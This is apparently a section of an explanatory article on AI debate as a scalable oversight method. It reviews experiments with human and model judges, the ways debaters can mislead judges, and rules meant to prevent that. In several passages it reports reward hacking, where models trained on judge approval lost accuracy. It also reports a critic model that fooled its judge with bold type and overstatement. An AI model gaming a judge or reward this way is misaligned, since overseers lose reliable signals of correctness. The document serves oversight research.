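An argument with twenty independent steps shows why stability matters. If the conclusion needs every step to be true and each has a probability of 99%, its probability is 82%. If Bob says 97% for each step, it falls to 54%, and Alice may be unable to prove that any one of his figures is two percentage points too low. But if the conclusion needs only fifteen of the twenty steps to be true, its probability is over 99.9% even with Bob's lower figures.

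The protocol therefore favours arguments that hold even if some of their evidence is doubted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who provides many tests, so that the code probably works even if Bob doubts that any single test proves it. But the theory assumes fixed rules for how the smaller claims support the conclusion, and a judge who had to weigh the tests informally could still average them.

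The protocol puts the burden of proof on the prover. This makes it safer but less useful, because it rejects some correct arguments that it cannot distinguish from obfuscated ones. An early version of the theory had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the paper's six authors later found and corrected the mistake.

There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on questions about long texts, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. They found that the debaters' incentives could go wrong even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

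### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments on debate, judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used longer debates in which debaters quoted the story and judges could take part. Half of New York University's debate team participated in the study, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

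In 2024, Khan and others found similar benefits when language models were the debaters. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate when the consultant was wrong. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, led judges to more accurate verdicts. The judges could not see the story, so some of the benefit probably came from the quotations rather than from hearing opposing arguments.

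Later experiments tested judges who already had an opinion. In 2025, Rahman and others tested debates on controversial claims, with human and AI judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided judges similarly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of their human judges began with the correct general belief and half with a false one.

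Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started so low that random guessing would have raised its score to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, each group probably had only about 80 to 90 people, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between the two final scores. Another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading debates. That increase does not depend on a low starting point, but it was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

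Combining the judges' verdicts by vote, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But voting cannot correct a bias that every judge shares. If all the judges average the evidence, they will all underestimate a strong case that includes weak points.

### When judges see arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of two-sided argument. Their 192 participants answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. They could talk to a language model that had answered three of the four questions correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half of them read two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

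Participants who had read both arguments moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 units of log-odds on average, compared with 1.60 for those who had not. (These are natural logarithms, so one unit is about 4.3 decibans.) The smaller change would raise a probability of 50% to 74%, and the larger would raise it to 83%.

The reduction may have been an improvement, although it looks like dilution because two opposing arguments weakened the influence of the model's answer. Someone who knows only that a model is right 75% of the time should move by 1.10, almost exactly as far as the participants who had read both arguments moved. The other participants had, on average, trusted the model too much.

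However, the average hides mistakes on individual questions. Reading both arguments made participants less deferential to the model but not much better at recognising when to defer. Those who read both were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and this difference could easily be due to chance. They did better when the model was wrong, but their probabilities were less accurate overall, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.376 instead of 0.329.

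In the published version of the study, Recchia and colleagues caution that one can conclude little from their results about more elaborate forms of oversight. The experiment also does not show what would happen if one side had five arguments, because each participant in the two-sided group read only one argument per answer.

### Experiments with model judges

Debate has helped model judges less consistently than human ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answers across many tasks. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

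Carro and colleagues found mixed results with newer models. The table shows how accurate some of their judges were before and after reading a debate, when the researchers had not told the judges to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
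| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small downloadable model, did no better than guessing after it read the debates. Dilution alone would not cause this, because it does not change which answer a judge favours. But dilution could have moved Gemma's confidence close to 50%, where other influences, such as the order of the arguments, can easily change a judge's answer. Gemma may also have had trouble following the debates.

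Elasky and Nakasako found in 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw the debaters' answers without their arguments did at least as well as judges who read a debate or consultancy transcript. The main problem was that judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. This weakness differs from dilution because the judges should have rejected those arguments completely.

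*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified conditions in which debate did help. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy. The score weighted recognising right and wrong solutions equally, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones.

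In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge was much less likely to check the solution after reading the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges treated the critic's opinion as something to summarise rather than a claim to test.

Checking each claim should protect a judge against a Gish gallop by letting the judge discard false ones. It only partly addresses dilution, because a judge who checks B's five weak arguments will find them all true and must still decide how much they matter.

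### More rounds and longer speeches

The closest researchers have come to varying the number of arguments is varying how much the debaters say. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening position, and found no measurable difference to the judge. A single good criticism provided most of the benefit, so developers who use debate to check answers may not need long exchanges.

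Arcadia Alignment found more benefit from additional rounds of debate. To imitate training with less compute, the group had models produce many solutions and selected those the judge rated highest. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval eventually made programming answers less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, and a rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further. But on formal proofs, the rebuttal round made the selected answers less accurate.

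To check whether the gains came only from the extra text, the researchers also gave proposers as many additional words for thinking as the longest critique and rebuttal contained. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs. This check controls for length but not for the number or strength of the arguments.

Arcadia Alignment observed that because its critics could not think privately before speaking, they often listed several supposed mistakes, realised they were not mistakes, and then found a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious of the critic. Averaging could produce this result, but so could a reasonable inference that a critic who has been wrong several times may be wrong again. Arcadia Alignment did not measure how much the false starts lowered the judge's belief in the real mistake.

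Debaters can learn during training what works on a particular judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first improvement in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind that used debate to train a model on competition maths. One copy of the model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and a model judge decided whether the solution was right.

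When the researchers trained a model to satisfy the judge without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off above that peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

The critic also learned to impress the judge by writing in capitals and bold type and calling mistakes catastrophic and irrefutable. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible reply, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. This suggests that a large volume of argument can mislead a judge, but the critic could also change its tone and its claims. The result therefore does not show whether adding true, minor points would have been enough to fool the judge.

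A direct test would add true but minor points to one side of a debate, as in the experiment suggested for legal submissions, and ask the judge for a probability. The points should go to the losing side in some debates and the winning side in others. A judge that averages the arguments would become less confident in both cases, while one that counts them would move towards whichever side got the extra points.

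### Protections in the rules of a debate

Most debate experiments already restrict how much each side can say. The debaters' instructions in the Google DeepMind paper set a limit of 150 words, not counting private reasoning. The collapse in its preliminary runs is the best evidence that some judges need such a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a limit could prevent the critic from explaining a serious mistake.

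A word limit protects only crudely against dilution, because 150 words leave room for several one-sentence points. Limiting the number of points would be more direct, but the limit would have to be strict. In the three-judge example, B's first weak argument lowers the averaging judge's estimate from 70% to 62%, and the next three lower it to 53%. A limit of four arguments per side would therefore prevent little of the dilution.

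If debaters quote a document that the judge cannot read, software can check that the quotations are genuine. This stops debaters from inventing evidence, as the rule against lying about pixels did in the experiment by Irving and colleagues. It does not stop them from choosing genuine but trivial quotations, and it might even help a debater who does so if the judge takes verification as a sign of importance.

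Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates between people about difficult physics questions. In unrestricted debates, judges often chose the wrong answer even when they were capable and motivated and spent about an hour on the task. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, changed the subject and reinterpreted their own earlier statements, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

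To prevent this, the researchers let each debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know how the argument later developed, so a dishonest debater cannot adjust the meaning of a statement to suit the latest objection. Debaters can quote the answers, and the judge does not have to read the rest of the questioning. AI systems can be copied, but in the human experiments teammates had to stand in for the copies.

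Cross-examination was meant to expose vagueness, but it might also help with weak arguments. A debater could ask the copy of its opponent how much more likely a fact would be if the opponent's side were right. If the copy admitted that the difference was small, the opponent could not later present the fact as important.

**Narrowing to one disputed claim.** Barnes and colleagues also required each side to support its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. The opponent could object to any of them. The debaters then argued about one disputed objection under the same rules, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The judge therefore decided a narrow question instead of weighing two long lists.

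This is the most promising protection against dilution when the answer depends on one claim. It works less well when every claim is true but the list as a whole is misleading, as when B presents five minor points as a strong case. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. That is fair to A, but the judge must then answer the same question that an averaging judge gets wrong.

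Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could instead summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent evidence can be added this way if the debaters measure it in log-odds. In the three-judge example, A could claim 9.5 decibans for its strong argument and allow B 0.8 for each weak one, which leaves about 5.5 decibans in A's favour, or 78%. B could dispute a figure, or A could argue that two of B's points repeat the same evidence, but the judge would never have to combine the arguments by instinct.

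Debaters would need a reason to give honest figures. Barnes and Christiano note that a simple contest rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore recommend a score that punishes confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerated figure has an average penalty of 0.184, compared with 0.098 for the honest one.

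Such a score works only if a judge can eventually establish whether each claim is true. The weight of an argument is harder to check, because most real arguments have no known likelihood ratio. The debaters would have to argue about the ratio, and judges may find that as hard to settle as the original question.
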